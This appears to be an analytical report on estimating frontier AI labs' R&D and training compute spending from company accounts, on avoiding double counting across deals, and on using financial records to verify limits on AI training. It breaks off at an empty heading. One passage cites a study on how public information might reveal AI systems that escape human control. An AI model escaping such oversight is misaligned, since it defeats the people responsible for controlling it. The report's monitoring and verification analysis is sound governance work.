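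MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The study estimated that the model cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the training cost reduces MiniMax's share to about 12%, close to Z.ai's, but the total R&D compute in that calculation still includes Hailuo's experiments. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, the share for the company's other models would be about 18%.

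Z.ai's 12.3% share for final training runs may be too high for a different reason. The company's disclosed R&D compute figure covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not the equipment it owns. Including that equipment would raise total R&D compute and lower that share.

The study also gives inconsistent utilization figures for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The range is 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the middle of the appendix's range would roughly triple the estimated cost of reinforcement learning, which matters most for models that rely on it heavily.

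The 9.6% share for OpenAI's final runs is based on weaker evidence about total spending. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Assuming three years would raise that to $3 billion and cut the final runs' share to 8%. The reports also relied on OpenAI's own projections for the last quarter of the year. The audited accounts give some support to Epoch AI's $5 billion total for compute, because OpenAI's R&D expense for 2024 was $7.81 billion, which leaves a plausible $2.8 billion for staff and other costs.

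The cost of the final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of both ranges, at $1.50 per chip-hour, give a cost of about $130 million. The high ends, at a higher price per chip-hour, give $1.2 billion, or 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute. Both extremes are unlikely, but a share of 15% would not be surprising.

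All these shares measure money rather than calculations. Chips are often idle while researchers fix errors or wait between experiments. If a final run takes 10% of the spending at 30% utilization, and everything else runs at 15%, the final run performs 18% of the calculations. Someone comparing a lab's spending with a legal threshold measured in FLOP would need the share of calculations.

### An illustration for Anthropic

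Applying the study's range to Anthropic's $5.93 billion gives an estimate of $0.57 billion to $1.34 billion for final training runs in the first half of 2026, or 6% to 15% of its total compute bill. The estimate covers every model Anthropic was preparing to release, so any single model would cost less.

OpenAI's share is probably the closest match to Anthropic's, because both labs work at the frontier. Denain and Wu expected labs further behind to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others' published ideas or train on stronger models' answers. MiniMax fits that pattern, and Anthropic had accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use in training. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three labs are too few to settle the question.

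Several things could push the true figure outside the range. One is that six months is a short period for such large projects. If Anthropic spent $2 billion on a final run lasting from May to August, half of that would fall in the first half of the year, and this run alone would make up 17% of the $5.93 billion. In a half-year between major runs, the share could be close to zero.

The ratios also come from 2024 and 2025. They are too low if reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of final training, and may be too high if Claude now runs many more experiments than human researchers could. The $5.93 billion includes staff use, which the Chinese labs' figures may treat differently. The result shows that Anthropic's final runs probably cost far less than its R&D compute, but it is too imprecise to show whether their cost rose from one half-year to the next.

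### The labs inside Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have no separate financial accounts, and their parent companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts and videos. Google rents chips to cloud customers as well. Epoch AI therefore estimates the labs' computing capacity instead of their spending. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

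For Google, Epoch AI started with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that the company owned at the end of 2025, of which about 4 million were probably installed. Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's computing capacity would go to Google Cloud in 2025, and the company expected just over half in 2026. But Epoch AI counts cloud customers' use of Gemini models as DeepMind compute, and it leaves out the recommendation systems that run on the other half.

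DeepMind's share is therefore above half only if cloud customers use more computing to run Gemini than Google uses for recommendations and similar internal systems. Suppose Google has 4 million H100-equivalents, split evenly between cloud customers and internal use. If cloud customers use 0.6 million to run Gemini, and recommendations and similar systems use 1 million of the internal half, DeepMind's total is 1.6 million, or 40%. Google publishes neither figure. Epoch AI guessed that recommendations and similar systems use more, which puts DeepMind slightly under half.

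Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some of them not yet installed. Outside analysts thought frontier AI and recommendation systems each used about half of its capacity in mid-2025. Meta then made frontier AI a higher priority and began renting computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the mid-2025 split was soon out of date.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The last column divides the top of each range by the bottom.

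| Lab | Central estimate, thousand H100-equivalents | 90% range, thousand | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it rents, so the main uncertainty is which chips they contain. Google and Meta have the widest ranges because the published audited accounts do not show how the companies divide their chips.

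These estimates cover inference as well as R&D. If between half and two-thirds of DeepMind's capacity went to R&D, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, its R&D capacity could be from 0.5 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That range assumes DeepMind divides its compute as the independent labs do, but inference may take a larger share because Google can show Gemini's answers to users of its existing products.

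### When training includes inference

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem. A program or another model then scores them, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, even though its only purpose is training.

As a rough rule, generating a token (a short piece of text) takes a third as many calculations as training on it. If a lab trains on every answer its model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the calculations. But chips usually run at lower utilization during generation than during training. If utilization were a third as high, generation would take as much chip time as training on the answers. If the lab also discarded half of the answers before training, generation would take two-thirds of the chip time. An outsider who classified chips by what they were doing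 would then count most of the training run as inference.

Synthetic data creates a similar problem for estimates of final runs. According to Rai, Claude already generates and processes training data and runs experiments at Anthropic. Suppose a lab spends $100 million having a model write solutions to programming problems. Denain and Wu's definition includes this cost in the final run if the model writes the solutions during reinforcement learning, but counts it as other R&D if the lab generates and stores them beforehand. The lab could therefore lower its final-run share by changing the order of its work, without spending any less on the model. This makes total R&D compute a more stable measure of training investment than the cost of final runs.

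The estimate of R&D compute spending still depends on how a lab divides the cost of shared chips. Anthropic does not disclose how it does this, though it assigns capacity where it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Suppose a lab pays $100 million a month for 1,000 chips. Customers use 700 at the busiest times but only 400 on average, and researchers use the rest. If the lab divides the cost by average use, serving customers costs $40 million and R&D appears to cost $60 million. If it instead counts all the capacity it must keep available for customers at busy times, serving them costs $70 million and R&D appears to cost $30 million.

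Price differences make the choice of method more important. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that about $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for July to September 2026 paid for short-term capacity. Such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the unaudited filing quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

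If short-term capacity cost 50% more and serving customers used half of all computing, allocating costs at the average price would assign 50% of the bill to serving customers. Because Anthropic buys short-term capacity to meet excess demand, it could instead assign the expensive capacity to customers first, which would raise their share to 58%. Switching from the first method to the second would appear to move about $800 million from research to customers, even if every chip kept doing the same work.

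## Combining the sources without counting the same money twice

A single computing deal can appear in the accounts of the lab that rents the chips, the cloud company that owns them, the firms that supplied them and the investors who fund the lab. Each company may report its part correctly, but adding the parts gives a total far larger than the value of the computing. Google's supply of computing to Anthropic is a good example because several of the companies involved now publish information about it.

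### One deal in several sets of accounts

In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, worth "tens of billions of dollars". Anthropic (2026) later announced a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom. In May 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) cited The Information as reporting that Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The minimum in Anthropic's prospectus is much lower, at $114.5 billion over just over seven years, or about $15.6 billion a year.

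Neither company has explained the difference. The $200 billion may include some of the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to take from 2028. The $114.5 billion is the safer figure to use because Anthropic published it and must pay it.

Google's side of the contract is in its cloud backlog, which was $513.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Alphabet's quarterly report (2026). The report does not name the customers. If Anthropic's part of the backlog is only its minimum commitment, it accounts for about 22% of the total. Adding Anthropic's commitment to Google's backlog would count that rent twice.

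Alphabet's commitments to its suppliers include many of the chips for the computing Anthropic has committed to rent from it, before those chips become capex. These supplier commitments rose from $811 billion in June to $1.08 trillion in the next quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet expects to recover part of that money from cloud customers, so adding its commitments to Anthropic's would count some chips twice, once at their purchase price and again as rent.

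Chip suppliers record sales of the same equipment that buyers record as capex. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Business Standard. Some of those chips will go into Google's data centers and count as Alphabet's capex, while others will go to the financing vehicles that lease equipment to Anthropic. In April to June 2026, Google also began recording revenue from TPU systems sold for customers' own data centers, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Alphabet's capex does not include those systems.

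Google has also invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Hindustan Times. Alphabet's quarterly report lists a matching $20 billion commitment to an unnamed "private company". Alphabet also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed. Any purchase under that option would reduce the $20 billion commitment by the same amount, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

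| Figure an analyst might add | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum payments to Google | 114.5 |
| The same payments in Google's backlog | 114.5 |
| Google's investment so far | 23 |
| Google's conditional investment | 20 |
| Share option, which would replace part of the conditional investment | 10 |
| Total | 282 |

The total is about 2.5 times the value of the contract, even without any capex or chip sales.

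Changes in the value of investments can inflate the total further. Alphabet recorded a $99 billion gain on its shareholdings from April to June 2026, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). Neither that gain nor the $72.4 billion charge Anthropic recorded because its own value rose paid for any computing.

### Choose one point and one period

Counting money at only one point in the chain, and over one period, avoids double counting. The right point depends on what you want to measure.

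| What you want to measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Computing that labs use | The labs' compute expenses for the year |
| New capacity that companies are building | Capex of whoever will own the equipment, including financing vehicles |
| Chips delivered | Chip sellers' revenue |
| Future rent that labs have promised | The labs' commitments, split by year |

Double counting can also happen across years. If Google buys servers in 2026 and rents them to Anthropic in 2027, adding the 2026 capex to the 2027 rent counts those servers twice.

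The lab's R&D compute expense is the best figure to count as training investment. Capex and chip sales are part of the cost of supplying that computing, and investments in the lab are one way of paying for it.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that buys from it. Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic by October 2025, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). It then invested about $20 billion more over the following year. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the first nine months of 2026, so Google probably invested more in Anthropic over that year than it received from it in rent.

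Critics worry that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Observer reports that the deals reminded some people in Silicon Valley of the dot-com bubble, when technology companies also depended on one another's spending. Broadcom's promised loans to Anthropic, for example, could cover about a third of the rent on chips that Broadcom helps design. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was a "concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. If a lab fails, a supplier that is also an investor can lose both future rent and the value of its shares in the lab.

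The companies reply that they are responding to customer demand. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the company was building the capacity it needed to serve its growing customer base. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July that demand still exceeded the company's investment, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията* (2026). Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, argued that AI companies have stronger finances and clearer ways to make money than dot-com companies did, but she called the useful lives of their assets an open question.

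The dispute combines two questions: whether the computing exists, and whether customers would still buy it without their suppliers' money.

Company accounts are good evidence that much of the computing exists. The cost of Alphabet's technical infrastructure in service, which includes only assets ready for use, rose by $43.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Alphabet had another $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service, which should not count as working capacity. Circular financing is no reason to subtract working equipment from an estimate, because a chip can train a model just as well if its supplier helped pay for it.

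Whether demand for computing depends on suppliers' investments varies by company and year. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion and its compute bill was $7.33 billion, so it could not have paid that bill from revenue alone. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion and its compute bill was $8.95 billion, and it still held most of the money it had raised, so it could have paid for that computing without new money from Google.

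The critics have a stronger case about future commitments. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in July to September 2026, or about $68 billion a year. That would not cover its $70.7 billion of commitments for the 12 months to September 2027, even before salaries and other costs, so Anthropic needs either more revenue or some of its investors' money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that overestimating growth by one year could bankrupt the company.

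OpenAI depended more on investors in 2025, when its costs were $34 billion and its revenue was $13.07 billion. About 9% of that revenue came from two of its own investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A lab's share of revenue from its investors is a useful measure of circular demand. Sales through an investor's cloud marketplace are different because the buyers are usually other businesses. Anthropic made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that figure does not show how much the three companies bought for themselves.

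### Comparing an owner with a renter

Measuring a lab's spending is harder when its parent company owns the chips. To compare such a lab with one that rents, an analyst can spread the purchase cost over the life of the equipment, then add electricity, operating costs and a rental provider's profit margin. The total is an estimate of what the same computing would cost to rent.

The table does this for one gigawatt of capacity, using the costs of Anthropic's first leasing vehicle and Meta's Hyperion campus. It assumes that chips last six years and buildings 20, that electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and that staff and repairs cost $0.5 billion a year.

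| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and related systems ($35 billion over 6 years) | 5.8 |
| Buildings, power and cooling ($13.5 billion over 20 years) | 0.7 |
| Electricity | 0.5 |
| Staff and repairs | 0.5 |
| Owner's cost | 7.5 |
| Landlord's margin | 2.0–4.1 |
| Equivalent rent | 9.5–11.6 |

The margin comes from Google Cloud, whose operating profit was 20.7% of revenue in April to June 2025 and 35.6% a year later. It is only a rough guide to the margin on a large chip rental, because Google Cloud also sells ordinary software and storage, and a customer as large as Anthropic may get a lower price. The company renting out the chips must also use part of this margin to pay interest on the money it borrowed.

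OpenAI's rent provides a check on the range in the table. Its data center capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, according to Epoch AI, and it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Dividing that spending by the midpoint capacity of 1.25 gigawatts gives about $12.8 billion per gigawatt, slightly above the table's range.

Without this conversion, an owner's first-year spending would be $48.5 billion per gigawatt, more than four times the rent for the same capacity.

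### An estimate for 2025

This estimate covers the R&D compute of five labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. It values all their computing at rental prices. It leaves out Chinese labs and smaller developers, which could add several billion dollars.

**From below.** This method adds up the labs' R&D compute.

| R&D compute in 2025, $ billion | Low | Middle | High |
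|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.0 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 6.9 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Total | 18.7 | 30.0 | 43.7 |

OpenAI's middle figure is the R&D part of its expenses to Microsoft. The low figure is half of its reported $16 billion cloud bill. The high figure is based on the assumption that a quarter of its other R&D expense, which totaled $8.59 billion, also paid for computing.

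Anthropic's middle figure is the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training. The low and high figures are its 2025 compute bill multiplied by its R&D shares from the first half of 2025 (about 51%) and the first half of 2026 (about two-thirds).

The other three labs publish no comparable costs, so their figures start from Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $23.3 billion on compute in 2025 and had the equivalent of 2.93 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of the year, or about $8,000 per H100-equivalent. The other three labs had about 3.19 million H100-equivalents, which gives $25.6 billion at the same rate. The middle case assumes 60% of this went to R&D. The low case uses the bottom of Epoch AI's capacity ranges and a 40% R&D share, and the high case uses the top of those ranges and a two-thirds share.

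The $8,000 price is probably too low for a lab that grew more slowly than OpenAI. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, so many of the chips it had in December had been in use for only a few months. If Google's capacity only doubled, its average chip was in use for more of the year, and the estimate for Google should be about a fifth higher.

The top-down method starts with hyperscaler capex and removes everything except frontier R&D. The October 2025 forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta total about $288 billion, using the middle of each range. Multiplying Microsoft's and Oracle's cash purchases for July to September by four adds about $114 billion, for a total of roughly $400 billion.

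| $ billion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex in 2025 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| AI part (60%, 75%, 85%) | 240 | 300 | 340 |
| With xAI's own AI capex added | 253 | 313 | 353 |
| Purchase cost of AI equipment in use (1.1 times the previous row) | 278 | 344 | 388 |
| One year's rent on it (20%, 22%, 24%) | 56 | 76 | 93 |
| Part used by the five labs (38%, 45%, 51%) | 21 | 34 | 48 |
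| R&D part (50%, 60%, 67%) | 11 | 20 | 32 |

The AI shares in the second row are assumptions, because the companies do not publish them.

The fourth row replaces the year's purchases with the equipment in use that year. Epoch AI found that hyperscaler capex was growing about 70% a year. At that rate, for every $100 spent in 2025, companies had spent about $110 in total by the middle of 2024. If equipment takes a year to enter service, the equipment bought with that $110 was in use in mid-2025. Alphabet's accounts support a similar delay, since its assets not yet in service at the end of 2025 equaled about ten months of capex.

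The rental percentages come from the one-gigawatt example. The labs' share comes from Epoch AI's central estimates for the five labs, which add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's working AI compute if chips take three months to install, and 51% if they take six. The labs' share of American hyperscalers' equipment could be higher, because the world total includes chips owned by other companies.

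The top-down low case is too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent at least $11.8 billion in the bottom-up low case. The middle cases are $20 billion top-down and $30 billion bottom-up, but part of that gap comes from how the top-down estimate was made. Using OpenAI's actual rent per gigawatt would raise it to about $24 billion, and including equipment that labs rent from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave would raise it further.

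The estimate from below is better because about half of its middle case comes from OpenAI's accounts and from reporting on Anthropic that Anthropic's prospectus later broadly supported. It puts the five labs' R&D compute at about $30 billion in 2025, with a range of $19 billion to $44 billion. The check from above suggests the true figure is more likely below $30 billion than above it. Treating all $400 billion of hyperscaler capex as training investment would overstate the figure by a factor of about 13.

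The total depends most on the assumed share of Google's and Meta's computing that their AI labs use. Moving both labs from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's ranges, with everything else at its middle value, raises the total from $25 billion to $38 billion. Doing the same for OpenAI changes the total by less than $5 billion.

Rental prices also include a profit margin for the owner of the hardware. Removing that margin for Google, Meta and xAI lowers the middle case from $30 billion to about $26 billion. The lower figure is closer to what the five labs and their parent companies paid, but $30 billion is better for comparing the labs.

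### Signs of a mistake

Several checks can catch a large error before it reaches a published total:

- **The lab's rent is higher than its supplier's cloud revenue.** Google Cloud's revenue in April to June 2026 was equal to about $99 billion a year. Treating Anthropic's $114.5 billion minimum as one year's rent would make one customer larger than Google's entire cloud business.
- **R&D compute is higher than total R&D expense.** For OpenAI in 2025, any estimate above $19.2 billion fails this test, and a realistic one must also leave room for researchers' pay.
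- **The labs use more chips than exist.** Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that 12 million to 16 million of them were working.
- **Spending jumps when a lab raises money.** The analyst may have counted the investment as spending.
- **Backlog grows after a change in definition.** In early 2026 Alphabet began including contracts of one year or less, so the rise in its cloud backlog from $240 billion to $513.9 billion in six months did not all come from new long-term deals.
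- **The total includes guarantees.** Alphabet's guarantees of data center payments could cost it up to $43.8 billion if the companies that owe those payments default. Until then, those companies make the payments, and their accounts may already include the same rent.
- **Chip deliveries rise faster than the buyer's capex.** The buyer may be reselling some of the chips. Alphabet increased its inventory in July to September 2026 to support TPU sales, according to IBTimes UK, and those chips will count as capex or leased equipment for someone else.

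## Using financial records to monitor limits on AI training

A government or treaty body that wanted to limit AI training could cap the size of a single training run, the computing capacity an organization holds, or the money it spends. Most laws and treaty proposals so far focus on the training run and measure its size in calculations, or FLOP. Financial records are better suited to monitoring capacity, because a company building a large data center has to pay many other companies, often years in advance.

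### What becomes visible, and when

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows the order in which information appears. The last three rows of the table cover events that are still partly or wholly in the future.

| When | Record | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Meta's note on assets held for sale; local deeds and permits | A large site exists and may change owners |
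| October 2025 | Joint venture announcement and bond sale | Location, partners and a development cost of about $27 billion |
| Early 2026 | Meta's annual report for 2025 | First four years' rent, the guarantee and Meta's maximum loss |
| Spring 2026 | Meta's quarterly report | Construction spending of very roughly $2.7 billion in three months |
| 2026 to 2028 | Satellite images; Meta's capex | Progress on the buildings; server purchases, mixed with those for other sites |
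| 2029 | Meta's quarterly reports | Start of the leases and first rent |
| Early 2030 | Meta's annual report for 2029 | First audited rent, and depreciation for the whole group |

Outsiders therefore knew where Hyperion was and roughly what it would cost at least three years before the first rent payment. Satellite images can provide some of the missing information between the financing and the rent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal AI systems that escape human control, reports that a specialist in such images said analysts can track large data centers through images and chip purchase announcements.

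None of these records will show when Meta starts a training run at Hyperion. If a run lasted from January to April 2029, the audited accounts covering it would come out about ten months after it ended. Those accounts would combine the run's cost with the cost of every other use of Meta's servers, including choosing advertisements.

The early warning also disappears when a lab rents an existing data center. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed the company's contract with Anthropic on May 20, 2026, the same month Anthropic's payments began. A monitor could have known about the data center for years without knowing that its main user was about to change. Anthropic planned to use the site for inference, but it could later switch some of the chips to training without a new payment.

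### How easily one run disappears in the accounts

The cost formula that Denain and Wu used for Chinese labs can convert a FLOP limit into a dollar cost. The table assumes that chips run at 25% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. It compares each run's cost with the $10.59 billion of R&D expenses that OpenAI owed Microsoft for 2025. The treaty limits come from a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

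| Size of run, FLOP | Who uses this limit | Approximate cost | Time OpenAI took to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A draft treaty on superintelligence, as a ban | $2.2 million | 2 hours |
| 10^25 | Another treaty proposal, as a ban | $22 million | 19 hours |
| 10^26 | California and New York, to decide which models their laws cover | $225 million | 8 days |
| 10^27 | Two other treaty proposals, as a ban | $2.2 billion | 11 weeks |

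A training run that costs as much as two hours of a lab's normal research could not be detected even in the lab's monthly accounts. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be large enough to notice, but only if the lab reported R&D compute separately and did not cut other research to make room for the run. Final training runs usually use less than half of R&D compute, so a rise in the total could also come from more experiments.

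A company's accounts are more useful for ruling out a training run than for confirming one. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $120 million even at the lowest price and highest utilization that Denain and Wu considered. A company that spent only $50 million on all its computing almost certainly did not do such a run, unless someone else supplied the chips or it had bought them in earlier years.

### Financial intelligence as a verification method

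Governments already use financial intelligence, the study of payments and other financial records, to find money laundering and terrorist financing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes financial intelligence among ten ways to detect secret data centers or training runs. The paper suggests requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers. Governments could then compare the payments with customs records. A payment for 20,000 chips with no matching import might mean the chips went to another country.

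In the United States, banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect certain crimes. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. The case is an imperfect model for monitoring AI training, because the bank had reason to suspect a crime, while buying AI chips is usually legal. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that many purchases have legitimate uses. They also warn that buyers could hide behind shell companies, bank secrecy laws could block investigators, and the monitoring might be too invasive.

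Later researchers disagree about how much weight to give the method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated its feasibility high and thought governments could have it ready in under a year. They expected a secret project might leave a substantial trail of payments. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, listed six main layers of verification, none specifically financial, and treated documents from suppliers as a supplement.

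The two assessments are compatible because they use different criteria. Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon governments could use each method, while Baker and colleagues wanted layers that could each verify compliance alone, even against a state determined to cheat. Financial intelligence is ready early because banks and investigators already exist, but it can't show what a chip is calculating.

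Koopmanschap and Barten found financial intelligence in only two of eight sets of proposals for international agreements, those by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. They classify it as a way to stop new chips from escaping control, not to find hidden data centers. Epoch AI's figures, which they cite, support that classification. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centers it had identified held only 15% of the chips. Sales records and company accounts are therefore much better at showing who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

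Ownership records can still expose a false declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit, would check members' declared computing power against records of who bought chips. If a company declared 50,000 chips but its suppliers had sold it 80,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 30,000.

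The evidence gets weaker as facilities get smaller. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the price Anthropic's first leasing vehicle paid, chips for a site that size would cost about $350 million, and a bank would probably notice an unknown company spending that much. Chips for a 0.1-megawatt site would cost $3.5 million, an ordinary sum for a medium-sized business.

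In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers very large private purchases easy to detect in a market economy but expects no single method to catch a state determined to hide its purchases. A state can pay through its own agencies and banks, and even China's openly announced projects are hard to track.

### Laws that use money as a trigger

A law can use a dollar threshold to decide which companies it covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. New York's RAISE Act originally had the same two tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the original version in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to replace the cost test, according to National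 Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state will apply basic rules to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and stricter ones to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue test is the same as the one in California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By August, three states had laws on frontier safety frameworks and Congress was considering several measures, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

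Neither state's revenue test measures training. A regulator can check revenue against audited accounts, but a lab that raised $10 billion, spent $3 billion on training and had no product to sell would avoid the stricter rules. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a "large frontier developer" in 2028.

A cost test has a different problem, because the amount of computation a given cost represents changes with the price of computing. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, $100 million pays for about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price per calculation halves twice, the same money pays for 1.8 × 10^26.

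At today's prices, coverage under the original RAISE Act would have depended on the FLOP test, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million. If that cost halved twice, coverage would have depended on the cost test, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would not have been covered. Under a law with only a cost test, a chip shortage would extend coverage to smaller models, because $100 million buys a third less computing if chips cost $3 an hour instead of $2.

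A FLOP test on its own has the reverse weakness. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a run above the limit, including many no longer at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that this was probably the most common criticism of SB 1047's trigger, and that lawmakers added the $100 million test to address it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The rules could apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI R&D or on compute passes a threshold. In 2025, a threshold of $1 billion in R&D compute would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which each spent less than a quarter of that in the 12-month periods that Denain and Wu studied.

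A company could try to stay below any such trigger by dividing its spending:

- **Between years.** A $1.6 billion project that runs from July to June might add only $800 million to each calendar year. Counting any 12 months in a row would prevent this.
- **Between companies.** A lab could have a sister company pay for half the work. New York's revenue test already counts affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A spending test could do the same, but it might still miss a partner that neither side controls.
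- **Between activities.** A lab could leave out failed runs, or count the cost of generating training data as ordinary inference. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that rules limited to the complete training run would let developers omit much of their work.

The last method is less effective against a trigger based on all R&D compute than against one based on a single model, because compute used for failed runs and synthetic data also counts toward the total. A lab could still move costs from R&D to customer service.

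### What private records could add

Several organizations can see far more than the public, but each obtains the information for its own purpose.

| Who | What they can usually demand | What limits its use for monitoring training |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Contracts, invoices and the method for dividing shared compute | They owe the client confidentiality and check whether accounts are fair, not what a model can do |
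| Tax authorities | Books, records and support for any tax credit | Tax law restricts sharing with other agencies |
| Lenders | Whatever the loan agreement promises, often including proof of delivery | They have no duty to tell a regulator and mainly want repayment |
| Securities regulators | Full copies of redacted contracts; in an investigation, documents and testimony | Their task is to protect investors, and they have less reach over private companies |

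The US tax agency may already hold a figure close to what an AI regulator would want. The federal research tax credit covers payments to rent computers for qualifying research in the United States, and the form lists those payments on a separate line. A lab that claims the credit must therefore separate its rented research computing from the computing it uses to serve customers. The figure leaves out chips the lab owns and research it does abroad, and a lab that doesn't claim the credit need not calculate it.

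Lenders learn about equipment sooner than tax authorities do. The lenders to Anthropic's first leasing vehicle release money as racks arrive, so they can follow deliveries within months. A regulator with the same information would know when Anthropic's capacity was growing, but not which models it was training.

US securities rules also let companies black out terms in the contracts they publish if the terms are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential. These are often prices and quantities, while names, dates and cancellation rights usually remain. Companies do not need permission in advance, but SEC staff can ask for the full text.

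New York's law takes a similar approach to safety documents. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the complete version for five years. The transparency report they publish with each new model must cover, among other things, the model's intended uses and, for large developers, risk assessments, but it need not include training cost.

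### Changes to public disclosure

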